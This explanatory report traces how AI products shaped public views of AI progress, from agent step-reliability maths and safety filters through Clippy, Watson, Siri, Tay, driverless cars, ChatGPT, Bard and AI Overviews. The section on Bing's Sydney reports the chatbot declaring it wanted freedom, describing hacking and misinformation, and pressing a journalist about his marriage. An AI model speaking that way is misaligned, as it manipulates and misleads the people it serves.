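| Success per step | 20-step task | 100-step task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts its failure rate on a 20-step task from 18 percent to 2 percent. Even 2 percent can be too high for a mass product, because an agent given ten million such tasks a week would fail about 200,000 of them.

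Real agents can do better than the figures in the table because they sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent gets 95 percent of steps right and repairs four fifths of its errors before they matter, its effective success rate is 1 − 0.05 × 0.2, or 99 percent per step. It then finishes 82 percent of 20-step tasks instead of 36 percent. Programming suits agents partly because they can run tests that reveal their errors. An agent that misreads which weekend a customer wants to travel may not find out until the customer complains.

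Failures also tend to cluster. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and every step succeeds, while the other half are hard, and each step has a 90 percent chance of success. The average success rate per step is still 95 percent, but the agent completes 56 percent of 20-step tasks, because it finishes all the easy ones and 12 percent of the hard ones. A company could release the agent for only the easy tasks if it could tell in advance which ones were easy.

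Another solution is to have a person check the important steps. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work asks for confirmation before it makes a payment or completes a reservation. When OpenAI introduced Astra, it added monitoring that could pause a conversation if the agent seemed to have misunderstood its instructions. Both measures make the product safer, but they make the agent look less independent than the underlying model may be.

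### Safeguards and law

Misuse filters make a product weaker in some fields than the model inside it. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 may block higher-risk requests about biology and cybersecurity, and that they occasionally block legitimate work.

Blocking harmless requests by mistake is hard to avoid when harmful ones are rare. Imagine that 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 99 percent of those while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the rest. It would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company can make the filter less strict, but then more dangerous requests get through. Until the company builds a better filter, a researcher with a good reason for asking may get a worse answer than the model could give.

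Checks before release take time too. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to, according to an announcement that Willison quoted. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and it told them which partners were taking part. It expected a general release within weeks.

Other delays depend on where people live. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, compared the US, EU and UK release dates of 375 language models released by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. According to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the models in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 models, so GovAI's total of 68 cases apparently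 counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places.

GovAI judged regulation the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Most involved data protection law, especially whether companies may train models on personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text products. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but the EU enforced its rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they applied to language models. In nine cases GovAI found other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product.

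These attributions are tentative, as GovAI acknowledges. A company that isn't ready to launch in Europe may prefer to blame the law, and outsiders can seldom check. Euronews (2026) attributed the whole 11 percent to data protection rules, which goes beyond the evidence. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its data ended before the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026.

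Regional delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model on the market. GovAI ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the UK never waited for the leading one. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could build on the model from the first day. Meta, whose models seldom led the index, had the most delays, postponing or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU.

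GovAI found no publicly released model that reached the EU or the UK late in the first five months of 2026. It did find several models, including Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, that companies gave only to selected organisations. It concluded that American national security concerns "may" now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation. GovAI was right to be cautious, because most Americans could not use those models either. The export order that took Fable 5 offline worldwide came in June, after the period GovAI covered. Such national security restrictions hold back users everywhere, so they do not necessarily put Europe further behind the United States.

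New features can still arrive late in places where the model itself is available. Computer History lets ChatGPT refer to a user's recent activity on a Mac. OpenAI launched it in August 2026 everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where Pro users got it a week later. In September OpenAI left the same countries out of the Pro launch of "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. It did not give a reason in its release notes, but data protection law is a plausible one because both features handle a great deal of personal information.

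### Phones, cars and offices

An AI company can replace the model behind a website overnight. Products that people carry, drive or use at work change more slowly, because the model has to fit other software, old hardware and rules set by others. A car may stay on the road for more than ten years with its original computer.

In offices, an administrator often decides when employees get a new tool. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work in July 2026, it left the tool off by default for large organisations during a two-week preview, and administrators could refuse it altogether. They also had to enable GPT-6.1 Sol before their staff could use it. An employee with an expensive account may still be using an old model because an administrator hasn't enabled the new one.

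Apple's Siri shows how long integration can take. In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that would understand what was on the screen, search a user's messages and email, and take actions inside apps. In one demonstration, Siri combined an email with live flight information to work out when someone's mother would land. In March 2025 Apple postponed these features, saying they would take longer than it had thought. In June 2025 its software chief, Craig Federighi, said the first design had worked but had not reached the quality customers needed, so Apple was moving to a new one.

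A chatbot that gives a wrong flight time has made one mistake, which the user may notice. An assistant with access to a whole phone has to find the right email among thousands, identify the flight, look up its status and perhaps text the result to someone. Each step can go wrong, and a text sent to the wrong person is hard to take back. Apple also had to make this work with other companies' apps while protecting private data.

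In January 2026, nineteen months after the first demonstration, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini models, and that a more personal Siri would arrive that year. In that time, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. iPhone owners could already use a newer model by letting Siri pass a question to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT could not search their messages to find out when their mother's flight would land.

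## What did AI products teach people about progress from 2000 to 2022?

Siri had disappointed people long before its delays of the 2020s, and Microsoft's Office Assistant had disappointed them before Siri. Microsoft introduced the assistant in Office 97, and around 2000 its default character, an animated paperclip known as Clippy, was the most familiar attempt at intelligent help. Clippy appeared when a user seemed to need advice. If someone typed "Dear" at the top of a page, it said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. It kept no record of what a user already knew, so it made the same offer to people who had written hundreds of letters. In 2001 Microsoft switched Clippy off by default and advertised the new Office with jokes about the paperclip losing its job. It removed the character in Office 2007.

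Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft had built a more sophisticated assistant than Clippy in the Lumière project. Their program estimated from a user's actions and apparent skill how likely they were to need help, then weighed the benefit of offering it against the disruption it would cause. The Office team used simple rules to decide when Clippy appeared, considered only the user's most recent actions, and left out Lumière's lasting profile of the user. Clippy deserved its reputation, but the jokes about it were poor evidence of what Microsoft's researchers could build. Microsoft never shipped the full prototype, so it is unknown whether it would have annoyed people less.

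### Machine learning that few people noticed

Horvitz also helped write a 1998 paper on filtering junk email, and this kind of research reached users in much better shape. A Bayesian spam filter learns from messages that people have already sorted. For each word, it compares how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the results:

odds of spam = prior odds × (ratio for word 1) × (ratio for word 2) × …

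Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and a message contains "refinance", which is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, "free", which is 5 times as common, and "Tuesday", which is half as common. The odds that the message is spam are 1 × 20 × 5 × 0.5, or 50 to 1, which is a probability of about 98 percent. This calculation wrongly assumes that words occur independently, but it still works well. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham reported that such a filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones.

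Users noticed their spam filter only when spam got through or a real message disappeared. Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connections, had been checking card payments for signs of fraud since the 1990s, but most customers learned of this only when their bank blocked a purchase. By about 2000, neural networks that Yann LeCun and colleagues had developed at Bell Labs were also reading more than a tenth of American cheques. In 2012, a much larger network of the same general type performed far better than researchers expected.

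The philosopher Nick Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that much advanced AI had entered general use without being called AI, because once something is useful and common enough "it's not labeled AI anymore". This habit is known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had long before defined AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. In an interview published by Oxford University Press (2014), Bostrom said that AI researchers sometimes complained about the effect.

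The AI effect makes AI progress look slower than it is, because people stop counting the field's successes as AI but still count its failures. After funding collapsed in the 1980s, many researchers contributed to this by avoiding the term "artificial intelligence" and describing their work as machine learning or statistics.

The habit has a reasonable defence, though. Before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people had taken good chess as a sign of general intelligence, because in humans the two seemed to go together. Deep Blue played superb chess and could do nothing else, so people had good reason to decide that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought. It would still have been a mistake to conclude that computers had made no progress.

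### Watson

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants ever to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. For each clue, it searched a large store of text, generated many possible answers, scored each one with a range of separate programs and combined the scores into a confidence level. It pressed the buzzer only if that level was high enough. It also wrongly answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities", but its confidence was so low that it bet only $947.

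IBM quickly presented medicine as the next step, and much of the press agreed. But a quiz clue has one short answer, usually already written down somewhere, and a contestant who isn't sure can stay silent. A cancer doctor works from incomplete and contradictory records, often has no single right answer to find, and cannot skip difficult patients.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise its doctors. According to a 2016 audit, the system had never got beyond testing, and nobody had connected it to the hospital's new electronic records. IBM developed a separate cancer product with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a hospital in New York. Doctors there trained the product partly on invented patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In one test case, Watson suggested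 giving a patient with severe bleeding a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

Hospitals often judged the product by how often it agreed with their own specialists. It agreed with them in 93 percent of 638 breast cancer cases in Bengaluru, but in only 49 percent of 656 colon cancer cases at a South Korean hospital. Neither figure shows whether patients would have lived longer by following its advice, and a system that nearly always agrees with the specialists is of little use to them. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

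Watson's failure in medicine was a fair guide to the research frontier of the time. No laboratory in the 2010s had a system that could read a patient's records and reliably choose a cancer treatment, so doctors disappointed by Watson understood the state of AI better than people who had only seen it on the quiz show. The failure was a weaker guide to future progress, because Watson was built from many hand-designed parts and researchers were already moving to neural networks that learned much more of the task from data.

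### Assistants that learned to hear

Apple launched Siri in October 2011 with the iPhone 4S. Early users enjoyed asking it for the weather or the meaning of life, but many soon noticed two separate weaknesses, only one of which went away quickly. Siri misheard them or fell back on a web search.

In 2011, researchers at Microsoft used a deep neural network, one with many layers, to transcribe recorded phone calls and cut the share of wrong words from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. Google put similar networks into Android's voice search in 2012. Apple later told the journalist Steven Levy that Siri had switched to neural networks in July 2014, and that its errors had fallen by at least half. Until that switch, iPhone owners had spent nearly three years judging speech recognition by a product that used an older method when a better one existed. In 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9 percent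 on the phone-call test, about the same as professional transcribers.

Understanding requests took longer. Assistants such as Siri and Amazon's Alexa matched each request to one of a fixed set of commands, then filled in the details. "Wake me at seven" became "set alarm" with the time 7:00. This worked well for alarms and music, but the assistants failed when a request didn't match any command or depended on something the user had said a minute earlier. Engineers could add commands one at a time, but never enough to support open conversation.

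For most of the 2010s, voice assistants couldn't really hold a conversation, and neither could the systems in research laboratories. By 2020, the assistants were no longer a reliable guide to what laboratories could build. OpenAI's GPT-3, which outside developers could apply to use that year, was often wrong but could write a plausible reply to almost anything, while home assistants still relied on fixed commands. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, Business Insider reported that the Amazon hardware team behind Alexa was on course to lose about $10 billion that year. Many people took the losses as proof that talking to computers had been a fad.

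### A photo label, a chatbot and a game of Go

Image recognition improved abruptly in 2012. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs had to identify the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories, and were counted correct if the right category was among their five best guesses. A neural network from the University of Toronto was wrong 15.3 percent of the time, while the next best entry was wrong 26.2 percent of the time. By early 2015 Microsoft had cut the error rate to 4.9 percent. The human error rate usually cited was 5.1 percent, which came mostly from one volunteer, Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student.

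A few months later, the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the product from using the label. Wired found in 2018 that searches for "gorilla" still returned nothing, even in collections with many photos of gorillas, and the New York Times found much the same in 2023.

The benchmark could not have revealed this problem, because ImageNet counted every mistake equally, whether a program confused two breeds of dog or made an error that would humiliate someone. An average score also doesn't show which people the errors affect. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Critics of Google Photos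 were right to conclude that a program could score well and still make serious errors that affected some groups more than others. But the scores also measured real progress, which made Google's searchable photo library possible.

The contrast was even sharper in March 2016. On March 15, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, completed a 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Two years earlier, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating a top professional would take another ten years. On March 23, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager on Twitter and learned from its conversations. Users found they could make it repeat their words and coordinated to feed it abuse. Microsoft took it offline within about 16 hours, after it praised Hitler and insulted women.

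The chatbot Tay made AI look stupid a week after AlphaGo had made it look brilliant, but neither was a good measure of the whole field. Many of Tay's worst messages repeated what users had written, so they showed little about how well a computer could use language. But no laboratory in 2016 had a chatbot that could talk sensibly about whatever subject a user chose, so Tay did not hide a much better one from the public. Tay also showed that the public will attack a system that learns from them, and that lesson has held up well.

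AlphaGo showed what neural networks could do when the rules never changed and a computer could score every finished game. It first learned from human games, then improved by playing a huge number of games against itself. A self-driving car cannot learn from millions of crashes on real streets, and it must react to other road users, who do not take turns as Go players do.

### Driverless cars

By 2002, more than a decade of military funding for driverless vehicles had produced only "a few slow and clumsy prototypes", according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, decided to hold a race, with $1 million for the first team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert on its own within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started on March 13, 2004, and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm got the farthest, covering about seven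 and a half miles before it went six inches off course on a tight bend and got stuck.

Most spectators saw this as a fiasco. Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come* argued that the team had advanced the technology by "light years" within a year. The university had an interest in saying so, but the next race supported the claim. According to DARPA (2014), five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in October 2005, and Stanford's winning car took 6 hours and 53 minutes. Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder* counts four successes, because the fifth vehicle exceeded the time limit. It adds that the result surprised some veteran roboticists, who had expected the challenge to remain unmet for years. In 2007, six of eleven teams completed a staged city course with moving traffic.

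Economists had also underestimated the technology. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers would struggle to do, because it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules that describe how a driver does it. Frey and Osborne note in *The Future of Employment* that Google announced its self-driving Priuses only six years later. Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write down all the rules, but they did not foresee how much engineers could achieve with detailed maps, better sensors and programs that learned from examples.

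Then expectations went too far the other way. *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, 2020) collects some of the promises. In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team and then Google's project, wrote that Google's prototypes could "drive anywhere a car can legally drive". In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would experience the technology within a number of years "you can count on one hand". In 2015 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla owners would soon be able to fall asleep in their cars and wake up at their destinations. But Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, didn't open its first driverless service to the general public until October 2020, and only in suburbs of Phoenix.

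These promises blurred the industry's distinction between levels of automation. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes but a person must watch the road constantly, at Level 4 it needs no driver within a limited area, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere a human could. A Level 4 car can rely on maps accurate to a few centimetres, which someone has to make for each new district and keep up to date. Leonard and colleagues explained that success in sunny Arizona would therefore not transfer easily to other places, and that recognising an object on the road is much easier than interpreting another driver's wave.

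At Level 2, the problem is that people stop paying attention. During Google's tests in 2013, one driver slept for 27 minutes at 60 miles an hour. Google gave up on cars that needed a person to supervise them and concentrated on Level 4.

Five years later, inattention contributed to a death. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official American investigation, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, it was designed not to brake hard but to rely on the operator to step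 in. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car, without fully replacing it.

The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor. The crash exposed a technical weakness, but Uber's decisions made that weakness fatal, and other companies had made different decisions. Still, Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) noted that the crash raised safety concerns about the whole industry.

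Disappointment with self-driving cars peaked in October 2022. *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (Chafkin, 2022), in Bloomberg Businessweek, described an emerging consensus that $100 billion of investment had produced little progress. Anthony Levandowski, a co-founder of Google's self-driving project, told the magazine that it would be hard to find another industry that had spent so much on research and "delivered so little" (quoted in Landymore, *Godfather of Self-Driving Cars Says the Tech Is Going Nowhere*). *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) appeared about a week later. The transport writer Christian Wolmar went further in December 2023, after the robotaxi company Cruise had taken its cars off the road. He called driverless cars AI's greatest test and said it had "failed miserably" (quoted in Naked Capitalism, 2023).

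Levandowski was right about the return on the money so far. But driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in San Francisco and Phoenix when the magazine declared that they were going nowhere. Cruise had 100 robotaxis in San Francisco in September 2022, although its technicians sometimes had to go out and move stranded ones, according to The Conversation. Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggested that at this rate it could reach a million by early 2026. But in November 2026 Waymo was providing only a little over half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

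Waymo's safety record on city streets is good. The company reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. That is 82 percent lower than the human benchmark of 3.77 for the same areas. The difference was largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Rear-end collisions fell by only 48 percent.

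Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with regulators, and outsiders can download the data. Its correction for the roughly 32 percent of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police is debatable. Without it, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage to 74 percent, which is still large. Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles yet to compare deaths. At the average American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its software, so data from older miles may not reflect how the current cars drive.

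The human benchmark leaves out freeways, which matters more for the events of November 2026. Waymo had begun taking passengers on Californian freeways a year earlier and offered such trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had also stopped them in May, after similar incidents, and had started bringing them back in late July. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* described a recall earlier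 in the year, after cars had driven past signs closing the ramps, but Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had finished the software update for that one on November 6, after a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that regulators were also examining cars that had passed stopped school buses, mostly after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. Two federal agencies were investigating why a Waymo had struck a child near a school in January.

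### Which lessons lasted?

Clippy, Siri's speech recognition before 2014 and the assistants of the early 2020s hid progress because their makers had left out better methods that already existed. Spam filters hid it by working so well that few people thought about them. Watson in medicine and Google Photos revealed problems that demonstrations had missed, because they were used on patients and photographs that their developers had not chosen.

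| Year | Product | Laboratory state | Lesson drawn | Later outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | Clippy | A prototype modelled each user's needs | Computers can't tell when people want help | Microsoft dropped it; the full prototype never shipped |
| 2000s | Spam filters, cheque readers | Learning from examples already worked | Few people noticed any AI | Larger networks of the cheque-reading type won ImageNet in 2012 |
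| 2011 | Watson | Strong at quizzes, unproven in medicine | First that medicine was next, then that it was hype | IBM sold most of the health business in 2022 |
| 2011 | Siri | Neural networks were starting to cut speech errors | Assistants are slow-witted | Hearing soon improved; open conversation took a decade |
| 2015 | Google Photos | Error rates close to a person's on ImageNet | Good averages hide harmful mistakes | Held; later tests found unequal errors in face analysis |
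| 2016 | Tay | AlphaGo won at Go; no good general chatbot | The public will corrupt a system that learns from it | Held |
| 2018–2022 | Driverless cars | Driverless taxis in a few areas | The technology is going nowhere | Over 500,000 rides a week in 2026, but none on freeways |

People were usually right about what a product could not do at the time, but much less reliable in predicting what would happen next. They erred in both directions. Brin expected driverless travel years too early, and Wolmar dismissed it when Waymo was already growing quickly.

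Narrower predictions held up best. Leonard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that driverless cars would spread region by region and that wide deployment would take at least ten years. Six years later, Waymo is in 13 areas, so this still looks about right. They also cited Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who had warned that the cars would have trouble with snow, ice and police officers directing traffic. Waymo's recall over hand signals came more than six years later.

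## What have AI products taught people since ChatGPT?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, few people inside the company expected much of it. Altman had shelved the chatbot earlier that autumn in favour of more specialised products, and OpenAI revived it only after those failed to catch on with its own staff, according to a Forbes article that Willison (2025) quoted. According to an account that Willison also quoted, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days.

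OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT from an existing model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. Outside developers had already been using closely related models for months. OpenAI then trained the model for conversation. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which replies people would prefer, then adjusted ChatGPT to write replies that the second model scored highly.

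OpenAI illustrated the difference between ChatGPT and an earlier model, InstructGPT, with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then described the visit as a hypothetical. The date of his death was almost certainly in both models' training text, but only ChatGPT's answer used it.

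Google had a similar system, LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation that it announced in 2021. From August 2022 it let people try LaMDA in an app, but only in a few structured scenarios. About a week after ChatGPT came out, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether they were losing their lead. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google's other products, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022). In October 2025 Pichai told a conference that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later if OpenAI hadn't gone first, NDTV reported. In April 2026 he gave another reason for the delay, that the internal version of LaMDA had been "a lot more toxic", according to PPC Land. Since outsiders could not compare LaMDA with ChatGPT in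 2022, it is hard to know how close the two were.

### Why a chat window changed people's minds

Before ChatGPT, most people who wanted to know how good language models were had to trust somebody else. AI companies published benchmark scores and samples they had chosen themselves. LaMDA became famous in June 2022 because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed it was sentient, but hardly anyone outside Google could talk to it and judge for themselves.

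ChatGPT was free and took no skill to use. A teacher could paste in next week's exam, and a programmer could paste in a broken function. These tests were better evidence of what ChatGPT could do than a company's samples, because the company did not choose the questions. If an answer looked doubtful, the user could ask a follow-up. People could also share screenshots of answers that surprised them, and these reached thousands of others within hours.

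Many people learned from ChatGPT in a week what researchers had been absorbing since GPT-3 came out in 2020, so it looked to them like a sudden breakthrough. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, tried to correct this impression in January 2023. He said ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" in its techniques and OpenAI was not particularly advanced compared with other labs, according to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*.

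LeCun was right about the techniques but wrong about OpenAI's position, though he could not have known this from ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4's base model five months earlier, and rivals did not release anything as strong until about early 2024.

In *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, Carpenter (2023) replied that packaging mattered as much as technology. Meta had learned this two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, when it put its Galactica model online and took it down after three days. Both systems made things up, but Meta had promoted Galactica as a tool for scientists, who found its invented facts alarming. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and listed false answers first among its known faults.

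### Bard's telescope

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) included an animated demonstration in which Bard suggested discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old. One was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. But a telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, as *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) explained. Bard's claim seems to be a garbled version of NASA's September 2022 announcement that astronomers had used the Webb telescope for the first time to photograph such a planet.

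Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value on the day news broke that its chatbot Bard had given a wrong answer in an ad. Coulter and Bensinger (2023) reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that investors worried Google was losing ground to Microsoft, and that a dull company event that day did little to reassure them.

The telescope error was weak evidence for that worry. Microsoft demonstrated a new version of its Bing search engine a day after the Bard announcement, and the engineer Dmitri Brereton soon found that Bing had misstated figures from a financial report by the clothing company Gap. Bing ran on a much stronger model than Bard but made the same kind of mistake. Google's staff could also have caught Bard's error by checking one sentence before they published it.

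Bard did make Google look less capable than it was. It ran on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power, although Google had described a far larger model, PaLM, in April 2022. Pichai later compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" racing against sports cars and said that Google clearly had more capable models, according to The Decoder's *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models*. Within weeks of opening Bard to the public, Google moved it to a version of PaLM, a better model that improved its logic and mathematics. Bard still stated false things confidently, as chatbots still do to varying degrees. The investors were also right that Google was behind, since even its better models were clearly weaker than GPT-4.

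### Sydney

On February 14, 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to the chatbot in the new Bing, which Microsoft had opened to a limited group of testers. Roose asked about its "shadow self", a term from the psychologist Carl Jung for the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free and alive, and described hacking computers and spreading misinformation. Later it said that its name was Sydney and that it loved Roose, and insisted that Roose's marriage was unhappy. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

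A week after writing that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine, Roose wrote that he no longer saw factual errors as the biggest problem with such models. He worried that they would learn to persuade people to do harmful things (*I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it*, reprinted in The Irish Times, 2023). He also acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot, that it was not sentient, and that it could talk about hacking but not do it.

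Most testers had much less dramatic conversations. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reports that they gave a thumbs-up to 71 percent of the AI answers they rated. Microsoft had found that chats of 15 or more questions could lead Bing to respond in unintended ways, partly because the model tended to match the tone of the questions. A chatbot's input includes the conversation so far, so after an hour of talk about dark desires, it is likely to produce more of the same.

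Few readers knew that Sydney was running on one of the strongest models in the world. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) reported Microsoft's confirmation in mid-March that Bing had been using an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. Bing's testers were using it while ChatGPT's users still had GPT-3.5, and many of the testers thought it was a malfunctioning search engine.

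Microsoft first patched the problem on February 17 by limiting chats to five questions, and Bing began to end conversations about its feelings. Microsoft gradually raised the limit over the following months. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in ChatGPT, after what it described as six months of safety work, long conversations seldom went the way Roose's had. This suggests that much of the problem lay in how Microsoft had prepared the model for Bing, and that further training could reduce it.

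Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) takes its title from a reply that a user in India, Deepa Gupta, had already complained about on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, attributing it to a chatbot called Sydney. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft said it had been testing a chat feature with that codename in India since late 2020. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, at first thought the post was a hoax because he found it hard to believe that Microsoft had gone ahead after such a warning. Scott had a point that users find faults that laboratories miss, but the company also has to read their complaints.

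### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google put short AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above many of its US search results. When someone asked how to stop cheese sliding off pizza, the summary suggested adding non-toxic glue to the sauce. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. Another summary recommended eating a small rock every day, an idea from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

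Morris (2024), in *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, concluded that AI could still be comically wrong. Many people online went further and took the glue suggestion as proof that language models understood nothing. The weak point was judging which web pages to trust. An AI Overview does not rely only on what its model learned in training. Google's software finds pages that seem relevant, and the model summarises them. Very few pages discuss glue as a pizza ingredient, so a joke recommending it had little competition. A model that answered from its training alone would have been less likely to suggest glue.

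The day before Google launched AI Overviews, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation and describe what a camera saw. Google had stronger models too, but a search engine has to answer billions of queries, each in a fraction of a second, so it needed a small, fast one.

In *AI Overviews*, Google admitted that its search summaries had sometimes misread web pages, and listed some of its "more than a dozen technical improvements", including limits on satire and on advice from forums. Google also showed the summaries less often. According to The Star's *Glue on pizza?* (2024), the marketing firm BrightEdge estimated that the share of searches with summaries fell from 84 to 15 percent, but Google disputed the figures, saying the sample was unrepresentative.

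Google had also switched off the summaries for the queries that produced the glue advice. In June a developer, Colin McMillen, got the advice again by asking a slightly different question, 9to5Google reported. This time the summary drew on news articles about the original mistake, including one by Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, who had made a pizza with glue and eaten it.

A more lasting improvement came only in 2025. In *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year*, Notopoulos (2025) reluctantly reported that the summaries had become much better and that she now used them all the time. This is one person's experience, but she had good reason to resent the summaries. Google had replaced the model behind them more than once by then, and in January 2026 it moved them to Gemini 3, which had come out two months earlier.

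### The letters in "strawberry"

In the summer of 2024, people discovered that leading chatbots often said the letter r appears twice in "strawberry", when it appears three times. Many concluded that a system that couldn't count three letters could not be reasoning at all.

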